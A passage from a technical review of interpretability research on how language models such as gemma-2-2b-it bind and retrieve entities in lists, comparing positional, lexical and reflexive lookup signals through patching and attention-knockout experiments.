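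Liu and Chen had more success with a test of what happens after the patch. They kept each unit in later layers within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on activity outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one set of interventions on subject–verb agreement. Those interventions came from a version of DAS that had to avoid the directions known to carry the relevant information, which strongly pushed the search toward other routes. TargetRebind doesn't search for a direction, so this kind of failure is less likely. The test worked much less well when every unit in a planted pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

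The model's answers favour the three groups that the experimenter chose in advance, which is some evidence against general disruption. If that were all the patch did, the answers would be scattered over the list. This doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that happens to produce the predicted answers. Holding the later units to their natural ranges during TargetRebind would test for such a pathway directly, at least if it pushed individual units out of range.

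## Is the reflexive pointer distinct from the answer itself?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that TargetRebind leaves two explanations open when a patched model answers "pie". The model may have followed a pointer to that word in the original list, or the patched vector may already have contained the answer.

The problem is most serious for questions like "Who loves tea?", where the target comes first and the reflexive share is largest. If the model retrieved these targets a layer or two sooner than the others, the patch would carry the answers themselves, and what looks like a reflexive lookup would be the result of a positional or lexical one.

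### An answer that the original doesn't contain

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate the two possibilities by changing one word. The original is still the four-group list with the question "What does Tim love?" The counterfactual becomes "Joe loves ale, Ann loves cod, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Its answer, "cod", appears nowhere in the original. A vector that held the finished answer would still make the model output "cod", because a finished answer doesn't depend on the list, whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no token to point to.

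The question in that version is about the last entity, where the reflexive signal should be weak, whereas the experiment used questions about the first entity. To reverse the example, suppose the original question is "Who loves tea?" and the counterfactual question is "Who loves pie?", with pie in the second group of the counterfactual list. The person who loves pie in that list is Ann in the standard design and Max in the modified one. Only Ann also appears in the original.

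| What the patched vector carries | Output if the counterfactual answer is Ann | Output if the counterfactual answer is Max |
|---|---|---|
| The finished answer | Ann | Max |
| A pointer to the answer | Ann | Nothing to retrieve |
| The number of the group (second) | Joe | Joe |
| The query entity (pie) | Pete | Pete |
| Nothing relevant | Tim | Tim |

In gemma-2-2b-it, patching at layer 18 produced the counterfactual answer under the standard design, but not when that answer was missing from the original list. Patching at layer 19 produced it under both designs. So at layer 18, the signal behind these answers still depended on the answer being in the list.

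The patch at layer 19 also serves as a control, because the model then outputs "Max" even though that word isn't in the prompt. If the vector at layer 18 also held "Max" and the model filtered it out for being absent from the prompt, the same filter should have suppressed it at layer 19. Such a filter would be useful, since the answers to questions like these are always in the prompt, but this result is evidence against it.

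This rules out a filter in the layers after 19. It doesn't quite rule out one that works only in the single layer of computation between the two patches, because a vector taken after that layer has already passed the filter in the counterfactual run, where Max was in the list. Such a filter would have to check the list for the word held at the final token, at the same stage where the model retrieves its answer. It's hard to say how this would differ from following a pointer that contains the word's identity.

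### Blocking the path to the target

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the same claim with an attention knockout, which removes nothing from the prompt. They returned to the standard design, in which the counterfactual answer occurs in the original list, and blocked the final token's attention to it. When they patched the layer before retrieval, the model no longer gave that answer. When they moved both the patch and the block one layer later, it always did. If the patch had carried the answer itself, the model should have given it in both cases.

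Knockouts have a side effect, which He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, designed their method to avoid. If an experimenter blocks a token before the softmax, the weights still have to sum to 1, so every other token gains. When the blocked token $b$ had weight $\alpha_{tb}$, the new weight on any other token $s$ is

$$\alpha'_{ts} = \frac{\alpha_{ts}}{1-\alpha_{tb}}$$

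If a head gave a token 80% of its attention, blocking that token before the softmax would make the head take in five times as much from everything else. The extra information from other list items could override an answer already in the vector. He and colleagues instead set the weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged in that operation. The later-layer control in the Gemma experiment partly addresses this concern, because blocking the token there didn't override the answer, but the heads in the two layers may respond differently.

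He and colleagues also found that copying a word from the prompt depends on attention in certain layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, they removed attention to the name that the model had to repeat, in windows of eight layers. Removing it in the first half of the model did little harm, but removing it in the second half caused many failures, especially just past the midpoint and near the end. This fits a process that fetches the word from its own token in later layers, but the study tested copying and doesn't show how the model finds the right token among several bound pairs.

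### What happens when a signal has nothing to find

The lexical signal should fail in the same way if the name it points to is missing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by replacing Ann in the counterfactual with a new name, so that the patched query entity had no match in the original. In a separate test, they replaced the target, as in the cod example. In both tests, the model relied on position alone, and its answers spread over the groups around the one the positional signal indicated. One layer later, the patch again produced the counterfactual's answer.

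The fallback suggests that the final token holds a positional signal even when another signal normally determines the answer. It also explains why the model still produces an answer when the pointer fails.

However, the paper's captions for these results don't seem to fit the three-lookup account. They pair the missing query entity with questions about the first entity, and the missing target with questions about the second. Neither removal should leave position as the only working lookup. A reflexive pointer can still find the first-place target when the query entity is missing, and the lexical lookup can still work when the target is missing but the query entity remains. The most likely explanation is that the captions swap the two conditions, since the reverse pairing would remove the stronger signal each time and match the main absent-answer test. If the captions are right, the signals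 depend on more of the original group than their definitions allow. The removal tests are therefore weaker support than the absent-answer test until someone establishes whether the captions are correct.

### Absent answers in other experiments

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, also patched the final token's activations from counterfactual prompts whose objects didn't occur in the original prompt. Their prompts put objects in boxes, sometimes added more with instructions like "Put the map in Box 3", and then asked what a box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, patches in the middle layers could make the model name the objects at the matching places in the original prompt. The identity of the counterfactual's own objects mattered only later, at around layers 30 to 40. As in Gemma, the final token carried information for finding the answer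 first and the answer itself later.

But this design would hide a reflexive pointer if there were one. The target object comes before the box in most of these sentences, and the reflexive lookup should be strong when the target comes first. Because every object in the counterfactual is new, a patched pointer has nothing to match, so the model should fall back on position. Experiments that use new answers to get a clean positional result may make a model look more positional than it is. The lookback study by Prakash and colleagues also used new drinks, but its targets came last, where this would matter less.

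A better test would have a copied pointer produce a distinctive answer, so that researchers didn't have to infer the pointer from a missing answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the model had to name the letter inside a given shape. The researchers paired images so that a copied answer would produce one letter and a copied pointer would produce another, the letter at the same location in the original image. Patches at layers 23 to 29 produced the pointer's letter. From layer 30 on, at least 95% of patches produced the copied answer.

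This is direct evidence that a model can hold a pointer at the final token for several layers before it holds the answer. But the pointer in the image task leads to a place, regardless of which letter is there. It is therefore closer to the positional lookup, so this evidence doesn't confirm the reflexive one.

### What does the pointer contain?

The reflexive pointer could be an address that picks out one particular token, or a search key that holds the answer's identity and matches any token with the same word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as a direct pointer, which sounds like an address, but their causal model stores the target entity and returns it if it occurs in the prompt, as a search key would. No entity occurs twice in their prompts, so in an ordinary run an address and a search key would lead to the same token.

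The patched runs give a little more evidence. In the food and drink example, pie is in the second group of the counterfactual, next to Ann, and in the third group of the original, next to Pete. A pointer that recorded only the token's place would lead to jam. To reach pie, the pointer must use something that both occurrences share, most likely the word itself, which an order ID ignores.

So the pointer probably does contain the answer's identity, in a form that attention can match against the list but the model doesn't yet output as a word. He et al. offer some indirect evidence that a model can represent identity separately from exact wording. When they stopped the other tokens in the prompt from attending to a name, the model gave a different name for the same person almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell".

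The later paper *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) groups lexical and reflexive lookups as "semantic" because both retrieve by information about the entity, and it compares their combined share with that of position. This grouping does not test what the pointer holds. Lee and colleagues looked more closely at what attention heads match, but they isolated only order and the query entity's name, and some of the attention scores belonged to neither. They also warn that different components may produce identical behaviour, which makes it hard to tell the pointer from the answer.

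It is still an open question whether the pointer holds any information beyond identity that would distinguish two occurrences of the same word. If Ann appears twice as the first entity of a group, the vectors at the two "Ann" tokens can differ only because of what came before them, so they can't yet contain what each Ann loves. Any extra information would have to be something like "the second Ann" or a trace of the earlier text.

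The closest existing test with repeated words concerns a different signal, the one that marks an entity as removed. Tang and colleagues put a pill in each of two boxes, told the model to remove it from one, and asked about the other. CodeLlama-13B wrongly treated the pill as gone from both boxes in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. The "removed" signal seems to attach to the word "pill" more than to one particular pill. A reflexive pointer might also fail to distinguish two uses of the same word, but these results don't test that.

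### A proposed test with repeated names

When the answer appears twice, the output doesn't show which occurrence the model used, because a model that retrieves "Ann" outputs "Ann" either way. Gandikota and colleagues avoid this problem in their list task by repeating the shape mentioned in the question and putting a different letter in each matching panel. Testing a reflexive pointer requires repeating the answer itself, so the experimenter needs another way to distinguish the two occurrences.

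One possible experiment, proposed here, would change what a head retrieves from one occurrence of a name without changing how the head finds that occurrence. The original prompt would have seven groups, with "Ann" in the second and sixth. At the layers where retrieval happens, the experimenter would replace the value vectors at the second "Ann" with those from a run where that token is "Eve", and leave the keys unchanged. A head that reads the first occurrence would then return "Ann", and one that reads the second would return "Eve".

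The final token's vector would come from one of two counterfactuals. In both, the question is about an Ann in the fourth group, so the positional signal stays the same and points midway between the two Anns in the original. The only relevant difference is whether the other Ann comes earlier or later in the counterfactual list. The food in the question would not appear in the original, so the lexical signal would have no match there.

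| What the pointer holds | The question is about the first Ann | The question is about the second Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Only the identity of "Ann" | Some mix of "Ann" and "Eve" | The same mix |
| Identity and which mention it is | Mostly "Ann" | Mostly "Eve" |

The comparison between the columns matters, so the mix in the first row needn't be even. A head may attend more to the earlier or later of two matching tokens for unrelated reasons. The experimenter would also have to check that the replacement works, by asking an unpatched model directly about the second Ann's food and seeing whether it answers "Eve". If the two columns matched, that would exclude only a record of which mention the question was about. A pointer that combined identity with the group number could still exist, but its effect would be very hard to distinguish from the combined effect of the reflexive and positional lookups.

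## Where in the network are the three signals written and read?

Most of the experiments so far patch the final token, where the signals end up. To trace where the signals come from, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also patched the entity tokens in the list and blocked attention between particular tokens, using box prompts in gemma-2-2b-it.

### Swapping what the entity tokens carry

The three swap experiments start from the same list, "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q", followed by a question. The experimenter replaces the vector at "A" with the vector at "A" from a counterfactual prompt, and does the same for "Q". The text stays the same, but the vector at each letter now holds whatever the model stored there while processing the counterfactual prompt.

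PosSwap reverses the clauses, so the counterfactual is "The ball is in box Q and the pen is in box A." Each object is still in the same box, but A now belongs to the second group and Q to the first. The question in the patched run is "Which box is the ball in?" The ball comes second in the original list, so a lookup by position returns A, the box marked "second." A lookup by name returns Q, because the ball is in Q in both prompts.

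LexSwap keeps the boxes in order and swaps the objects, giving "The ball is in box A and the pen is in box Q." After the patch, box A is still marked "first", but its label is now "ball". For the same question as before, a lookup by name now returns A, and a lookup by position returns Q.

RefSwap uses the same pair of lists as LexSwap but asks "What is in Box Q?" The target now comes before the query entity, so the token "Q" can hold a pointer back to it. The patch gives "Q" a pointer to the pen. If the model follows that pointer, it answers "pen", and otherwise it answers "ball". (The paper's table lists the two outcomes as A and Q, which looks like a slip, since the question asks for an object.)

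| Design | "A" carries after the patch | "Q" carries after the patch | Question | Answer if the model uses the swapped signal | Answer otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PosSwap | second, pen | first, ball | Which box is the ball in? | A | Q |
| LexSwap | first, ball | second, pen | Which box is the ball in? | A | Q |
| RefSwap | first, pointer to ball | second, pointer to pen | What is in Box Q? | pen | ball |

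Each swap sets one signal against another. In PosSwap, position leads to A while the name still leads to Q, and in LexSwap it is the other way round. A swap can therefore score low even when the entity tokens carry the signal, because a stronger one may have overridden it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the swaps succeeded almost exactly as often as the corresponding patches at the final token. We would expect this if the final token's signals work by matching these labels or, in the reflexive case, by passing the pointer on.

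The swaps worked only in layers 12 to 19 for the positional and lexical signals, and only in layers 6 to 12 for the reflexive signal. If the experimenter patches too early, later layers can read the original list again and restore the original information. If the experimenter patches too late, other tokens have already read that information.

A token can't attend to a question that comes after it, so the vectors at "A" and "Q" are the same whether the question asks for a box or for an object. So in the examples above, LexSwap and RefSwap insert identical vectors into identical lists. A patch at layer 8 can change the answer to "What is in Box Q?", so the vector at "Q" must already hold something that identifies the pen. But the same patch doesn't reliably change the answer to "Which box is the ball in?", which depends on information in place from about layer 12. Either the model stores the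 pointer and the label separately, or it stores one record early and refreshes it later. The swaps can't distinguish these possibilities, because a refreshed record would also undo an early patch.

### The route through the question

Gur-Arieh and colleagues next used attention knockouts to find out how the signals reach the final token. A knockout blocks one route while the model answers an ordinary prompt, and the drop in accuracy indicates how much the model depended on that route. Unlike the patches, a knockout doesn't create a conflict between signals.

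In "Which box is the medicine in?", the query entity is "medicine". Blocking the final token's attention to that word in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. The same layers mattered whether the question asked for the object or the box.

Some of the remaining 37% accuracy came from information that reached the final token indirectly, through the next word, "in". When the researchers blocked the final token's attention to both "medicine" and "in", accuracy fell to 8%. Blocking "in" alone lowered it by only one percentage point, so the indirect route matters only when the final token can't attend to "medicine". In another test, they blocked the final token's attention to "medicine" but not to "in", and stopped "in" from attending to "medicine". Accuracy was 6%. So "in" has only a copy of the information in "medicine", and nearly all the information about which group the question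 concerns passes through the query entity.

Only the reflexive lookup requires the query entity to collect a pointer from the list, so the two lookups should give different results when the question's tokens can't attend to the list.

The researchers tested the reflexive case with questions like "What is in Box Q?" They stopped the "Q" in the question from attending to the earlier "Q" and to the token just after it. The block was most effective in layers 8 to 12, where it reduced accuracy to 6%. Blocking attention to the other entity in the group, here the ball, had no effect. So the information used to find the ball reaches the question's "Q" from the earlier "Q" rather than from the ball itself, in nearly the same layers where RefSwap revealed the pointer.

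The lexical results were very different. For questions like "Which box is the ball in?", accuracy was still 86% when the researchers blocked the question's "ball" from attending to the correct box in every layer, and 90% when they blocked it from attending to any entity token in the list, again in every layer.

It's odd that the larger block did less damage. The gap may be noise, but it could also come from the side effect of knockouts discussed earlier, where the weight taken from a blocked token goes to the others. Blocking only the right box sends some of that weight to the wrong boxes, which could make a wrong answer more likely. Blocking all the entity tokens sends the weight to words less related to the answer.

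Put together, the layers give a rough schedule for "What is in Box Q?":

1. From about layer 6, the "Q" in the list holds a pointer to "ball".
2. In layers 8 to 12, the "Q" in the question reads the pointer from the earlier "Q".
3. In layers 11 to 16, the pointer passes from the question's "Q" to the final token.
4. By layer 18, the final token holds the pointer, and one layer later it holds the answer.

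The lexical signal for "Which box is the ball in?" needs neither of the first two steps. The identity of "ball" passes from the question to the final token in layers 11 to 16. The box tokens only need their labels by the time the model looks for a match at the final token, so a swap can still change the answer as late as layer 19. The reflexive pointer has to leave the list much earlier because it goes through an extra step. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain its early window the same way.

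The schedule fits the proposed extra retrieval well, but the drop to 6% isn't specific to the reflexive signal. To answer "What is in Box Q?" by position, the model must first determine that Q is in the second group, and it would most likely read that from the earlier "Q" too. The knockout therefore probably removed both the positional and reflexive signals, which would explain why accuracy fell so far even though the model could fall back on position in the tests where the pointer had no match. RefSwap is better evidence for the pointer because it changes what "Q" points to without changing the group numbers.

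The same reasoning applies to the 90% result. If the question's "ball" can't read the list, it shouldn't receive its group number, so the positional lookup should fail. The lexical lookup would then be enough for most questions without position. That would be a stronger result than the patched shares can show, because no signals conflict here. But the researchers blocked only the entity tokens in this test. In the reflexive test they also had to consider the token after the earlier mention, and a group number could reach the question through such a token. Repeating the lexical test with those tokens blocked too would help settle whether position contributed.

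### How an attention head finds the right box

Knockouts identify which tokens exchange information, but they don't explain why a head attends to one box rather than another. Lee and colleagues studied this by breaking down the score that a head computes before the softmax. A head might compare group numbers along one set of directions and names along another. To find each set, Lee and colleagues collect many pairs of queries and keys in which a chosen feature matches, and many in which it doesn't. They average the product $\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top$ over each collection and subtract:

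$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

They call $\Delta C$ the contrastive covariance. Each entry measures how much more a query coordinate covaries with a key coordinate when the feature matches than when it doesn't.

A simplified case shows why the subtraction isolates the feature. Suppose that the final token and the box tokens each encode two features, $\mathbf{z}_1$ and $\mathbf{z}_2$, and that the model adds them together:

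$$\mathbf{q} = W_Q(B_1\mathbf{z}_1 + B_2\mathbf{z}_2), \qquad \mathbf{k} = W_K(A_1\mathbf{z}_1' + A_2\mathbf{z}_2')$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ determine the directions that hold each feature. In the matching pairs, $\mathbf{z}_1' = \mathbf{z}_1$. In the other pairs, $\mathbf{z}_1'$ is some different value, $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_1$. If the second feature behaves the same way in both collections, it cancels and leaves

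$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1 \Big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{z}_1\mathbf{z}_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{z}_1\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_1^\top]\Big) A_1^\top W_K^\top$$

Only the first feature remains. The derivation assumes that the features are independent and average to zero, and it ignores noise.

The last step is a singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U\Sigma V^\top$, which sorts the directions by how much they contribute. The leading columns of $U$ are directions in query space, and those of $V$ are the matching directions in key space. Lee and colleagues keep the smallest number $r$ that accounts for 99% of the total:

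$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2 \;\geq\; 0.99\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. They first tried this on a small model trained on an artificial task, where they knew how many dimensions each feature had. The method recovered the right numbers as long as the two features together fitted into the head's dimensions. When they didn't fit, the estimates became unreliable.

### Separating order from name

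For the binding experiments, Lee and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, each with nine objects in nine lettered boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z. The question named an object and asked for its box. They took the query from the final token and the keys from the box letters, and kept the nine heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. That threshold is above the 11% expected from guessing, but a head could still meet it while attending to the correct box less than half the time.

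The correct box matches the question in both order and name, so the researchers needed a different comparison for each. Let $g$ be the group that the question concerns and $\mathbf{k}_g$ the key at its box. The two contrasts are

$$\Delta C_{\text{order}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}_g^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}_i^\top]_{\,i\neq g}, \qquad \Delta C_{\text{lex}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}_g^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}_g'^\top]$$

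The comparison for order is with boxes in other groups. Every prompt contained the same objects in shuffled order and asked about the same one, so that object's place in the list varied but its name didn't. The comparison for the name is with $\mathbf{k}_g'$, the key at the same box in a copy of the prompt with the jam replaced by a pen. The box is in the same place in both versions, so the effect of order should cancel out.

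Fixing the name may not fully remove it from the order contrast. The correct box always has the label "jam" and the other boxes never do, which could leave one constant direction in $\Delta C_{\text{order}}$ unless the researchers also subtracted the average query. A single stray direction would make a difference because most heads have only two or three order directions, compared with nine or ten for names. This is less of a concern for the interventions, which used objects that the question had never named when the researchers estimated the order directions.

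For the interventions, the researchers took 1,000 new prompts and chose a wrong box at random in each. They then altered the keys of the correct box and the wrong box along the order directions, the name directions or both. If $V$ now holds only the directions that the experimenter wants to change, exchanging that part gives the correct box the key

$$\hat{\mathbf{k}}_{\text{right}} = \mathbf{k}_{\text{right}} - VV^\top\mathbf{k}_{\text{right}} + VV^\top\mathbf{k}_{\text{wrong}}$$

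and the wrong box gets the reverse. Changing either part alone moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box. Changing both moved most of it. Random sets of directions of the same size had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues also ran these interventions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Unlike TargetRebind, these interventions could move position and name separately, at least in the keys of these heads. The result also means that a single head can use both position and name, so a model doesn't need a separate head for each. When one head uses both, the mixing happens inside its attention score.

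An invented example shows how combining order and name could help in a long list. Suppose the order part of the score is 2 for the correct box and 1.5 for its neighbour, because their numbers are similar, and the name part is 2 for the correct box and 0 for the neighbour. With order alone, the correct box gets $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, times the neighbour's weight, and with the name alone it gets $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times. The scores add before the softmax, so with both it gets $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times. The weak order signal still helps, and the name prevents the head from blending the two neighbouring answers.

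However, the interventions measured where the heads attended but not what the model answered, and other heads could compensate for a change in one of them. The interventions also covered only the last stage, where heads at the final token locate a box, so they do not show which heads write the labels or carry the name from the question.

### How much of the score do order and name explain?

Lee and colleagues also split each head's scores into parts. They project the query onto the order directions, then project what is left onto the name directions, and call the rest unexplained:

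$$\mathbf{q}_{\text{order}} = P_{\text{order}}\,\mathbf{q}, \qquad \mathbf{q}_{\text{lex}} = P_{\text{lex}}(\mathbf{q} - \mathbf{q}_{\text{order}}), \qquad \mathbf{q}_{\perp} = \mathbf{q} - \mathbf{q}_{\text{order}} - \mathbf{q}_{\text{lex}}$$

where $P = UU^\top$ for the relevant set of query directions. The attention score is linear in the query, so the score for each token $i$ splits in the same way:

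$$\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_{\text{order}}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\mathbf{q}_{\text{lex}}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\mathbf{q}_{\perp}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The researchers remove order first because it takes up fewer dimensions, so any overlap between the two sets of directions counts as order.

In Lee and colleagues' worked example, the name contributed more to the head's scores than order did, but they caution that this may only reflect the larger number of name directions. The split also revealed errors that may not show in the final attention weights. The order part wrongly gave some of its score to box B, and the name part wrongly gave some to box A. Part of the score remained unexplained, even though the researchers had chosen this head because it finds the right box.

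Lee and colleagues did not measure the reflexive signal, but it should contribute little here because their questions ask for the last entity in the group. The unexplained part could include anything else the head responds to, such as whether a token is a box letter at all, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the reflexive signal.

The method can't find such features by itself, because someone has to decide in advance which pairs count as a match. Lee and colleagues see removing this requirement as a next step, though they expect difficulty with features that differ in their number of dimensions.

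The existing method could probably isolate the reflexive pointer if the keys came from the objects instead of the boxes. For "What is in Box Q?", the experimenter would keep the query fixed and compare the key at "ball" with the key at the object that replaces it in a copy of the list. Both objects are at the same place in the list, so the effect of order would cancel, and the key at "ball" couldn't contain the letter Q, which comes later. The question doesn't mention the ball either, so any remaining match would have to come from something about the ball that the final token had already received. The experimenter would need to use heads that act before the final token holds the answer, since otherwise the match could come from the answer itself.

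## How does the weight on each signal shift along the list?

In their main experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran TargetRebind on gemma-2-2b-it with lists of 20 three-entity groups. They patched the final token at layer 18 and sorted the answers by the positional index, which is the group in the original list that the patched position points to. The lexical and reflexive indices could fall anywhere else in the list.

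When the positional index was at the beginning or end of the list, position determined the answer almost alone. In the middle, the model gave the positional answer only about 20% of the time, which is still well above chance, so position has some influence everywhere. The share of positional answers therefore forms a U when plotted against the positional index.

The strength of each signal seems to depend on where that signal itself points. When the positional index is 1, the name and the pointer usually lead to the middle of the list, so position doesn't prevail at the ends just because the competing signals are weak there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also sorted the box-task trials by lexical index and found that lexical effects were weaker at the ends and stronger in the middle, the opposite of the positional pattern. A name that points to group 1 mostly competes with weak positional signals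 from the middle, yet its effect is still relatively weak. In an ordinary run, where all the signals point to the same group, a question about the first group gets a strong positional signal and a weaker lexical one, and a question about the tenth group gets the reverse.

Unpatched accuracy in the tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues stays above 98% as the list grows, so this change in the mixture isn't a failure. That figure is an average, but even if all the mistakes concerned the ten middle groups, accuracy on those groups would still be above 96%, assuming every group comes up equally often.

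### A blurred signal

The lexical and reflexive lookups account for only some of the answers that the positional lookup fails to predict in the middle of the list. Many of these answers are mixed outcomes, which match none of the three predictions. To see where the mixed outcomes come from, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made a confusion matrix, a grid of the positional index against the group that contained the model's answer, leaving out answers that the lexical or reflexive lookup predicted.

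In the middle of the list, the remaining answers spread out around the diagonal of this grid and became rarer with distance from it. A model that misses group 10 is therefore more likely to answer from group 9 or 11 than from group 2. The positional signal is still informative in these cases but only approximate, since a precise signal would put every remaining answer on the diagonal.

The same pattern appears in the model's scores for each answer before it turns them into probabilities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged these scores over many trials with the same positional index. The average had a high, narrow peak for the first and last groups and a low, wide hump for middle groups.

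Two different processes could produce that hump. On a single trial, the model might encode a precise position that is slightly wrong, such as 11 when the answer is in group 10, or a vague position that favours groups 9, 10 and 11. Averages over many trials would look alike. The difference affects how the lookups combine, because a name could easily decide between three roughly equal candidates but would have to outweigh a precise wrong position. The width of the hump on individual trials would help to tell the two processes apart.

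Gur-Arieh and colleagues also looked for the blur in the activations, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's vectors. They used multinomial logistic regression, which separates the groups with flat boundaries, to predict each group's number. They trained probes at every layer, on both the entity tokens in the list and the final token, for lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to identify, while the middle groups overlapped substantially. The overlap increased with the number of groups.

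This suggests that the blur is already in the list's labels before the model reads the question. A probe with a flat boundary can miss information that a more complex classifier would find. But attention heads also compare linear projections of these vectors, so that information is probably hard for a head to use too. The probes don't show that the model uses the same directions as the classifier, so for that we have to rely on the patches, which show errors in the same part of the list.

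### Why the ends are sharper

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* offers its crowded addresses as an explanation for this noise and includes a simple model of how spacing affects retrieval. Suppose that the final token holds the address of the right fact plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the model reads whichever fact has the nearest address. If the closest competing address is at distance $d$, the chance of reading the right fact is at most

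$$1 - \bar{\Phi}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\bar{\Phi}(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The limit falls as the addresses move closer together.

We can extend this model to show that the ends would have an advantage even if the addresses were evenly spaced. Put all 20 on a straight line with distance $d$ between neighbours. A middle group has a neighbour on each side, while the first and last groups have only one, so

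$$p_{\text{middle}} = 1 - 2\,\bar{\Phi}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right), \qquad p_{\text{end}} = 1 - \bar{\Phi}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

If $d$ is half of $\sigma$, the model reads the right fact about 20% of the time in the middle and 60% at the ends. So accuracy could be much higher at the ends than in the middle even if the model doesn't represent the end groups any better. These numbers aren't a fit to the Gemma results, where names and pointers also affect the answer.

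With even spacing, however, only the first and last groups would have an advantage, because group 2 already has neighbours on both sides. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the inputs on which a causal model correctly predicts the effects of patches, rather than averaging over all inputs. In gemma-2-2b-it with ten groups, the positional lookup was faithful for the first three groups and the last one, but less so for groups 4 to 9. Having only one neighbour can't explain why groups 2 and 3 do well, so the model probably does separate the early numbers better. At the other end, only the final group stands out, as we would expect if it benefits from having no group after it.

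Position works well for looking up group 10 when it ends the list, but poorly when it's in the middle of 20. The number stored at group 10 can't explain this difference by itself, because a model reading from left to right computes it without access to later groups. If two lists are identical through group 10, the vectors at that group are identical too, whether or not ten more groups follow.

One possible explanation is that no later group competes with the last group. Another is the wording, since the box and music prompts that Gur-Arieh and colleagues print have "and" before the last clause, which may signal that the list is about to end. A third is that the final token comes after the whole list, so the model could identify the last group as the most recent one without counting to 20. Removing the "and" would test the second explanation, but separating the other two would be harder.

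### Which lookup takes over in the middle

In the middle of the list, the signal that makes up for position depends on the target's place in its group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model used the reflexive lookup when the target came first and mainly the lexical lookup when it came last. When the target was the middle entity, the model used both, to differing extents.

Word order predicts this pattern. A large lexical share for first-place targets would have counted strongly against the account. The result for middle targets is a weaker test because word order allows both lookups there and doesn't determine how the model should divide the weight between them.

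The positional share forms a U along the list for all three target places. So the target place affects which other signal the model uses, but the model always relies on that signal in the middle of the list. In the older seven-group studies the target always came early, but that can't fully explain their poor results for position, because position is also unreliable in the middle when the target comes last.

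### How the signals interact

To see how the signals affect one another, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed the positional index at 6 and the reflexive index at 14, then moved the lexical index along the list. The average scores had a broad peak around group 6 and sharp peaks at group 14 and at the group matching the lexical index.

As the lexical index approached the positional index, the lexical peak grew and the positional contribution shrank. When the two indices were far apart, neither signal affected the other. When the lexical index approached the reflexive index, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this combination of boosting and suppression "competitive synergy".

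Adding the signals together explains why the lexical peak grows near group 6, since a peak on top of a hump is higher than one on flat ground, but not why the positional contribution shrinks. Both effects could occur if the signals combine inside an attention head, because any weight that one token gains there has to come from the others. The work on query and key directions suggests that the signals can combine this way.

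For example, suppose a head scores 20 groups. Order adds 2 to the score of group 6 and 1.5 to the scores of groups 5 and 7, and the name adds 3 to the score of the group it points to. All other scores are zero.

| Group that the name points to | Attention to that group | Attention to group 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (next to the positional index) | 76% | 6% |
| 15 (far from the positional index) | 38% | 14% |

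The name gets twice as much weight when it points to group 7, because group 7 already has some support from order. Group 6 loses more than half of its weight. Once the name points outside the hump, its exact distance makes no difference. This matches the reported interaction between position and name, although the experiment measured the model's answer scores, not the attention of a single head.

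The same head can't explain why the reflexive signal suppresses a nearby lexical signal. If both signals are perfectly sharp, a pointer to group 14 adds nothing to the score of group 13, and a name that points to group 13 should work as well as one that points to group 18. Either the peaks have a width that is hard to see in the averages, or the two signals interfere in some other way. Treating them as separate spikes is therefore a simplification.

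All of these interactions come from prompts in which the signals disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also changed the music task so that position agreed with the reflexive signal for first-place targets and with the lexical signal for last-place targets. In both cases, the model consistently gave the answer that the two signals pointed to.

This is closer to an ordinary run than the main experiment, and it fits the high accuracy on unpatched prompts. It also supports the idea that a blurred position can still help. But we can't tell from consistent answers how much position contributes, since a sharp enough name signal could produce the same result by itself.

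### More groups or more text?

Lists of 20 groups contain more entities to keep apart, and more words, than the short lists in earlier studies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues first varied both together by running TargetRebind on every list length from 3 to 20, using the box and music tasks in gemma-2-2b-it and Alibaba's qwen2.5-7b-it. Position remained effective for the first and last groups at every length, but it became less effective for the middle groups as the list grew.

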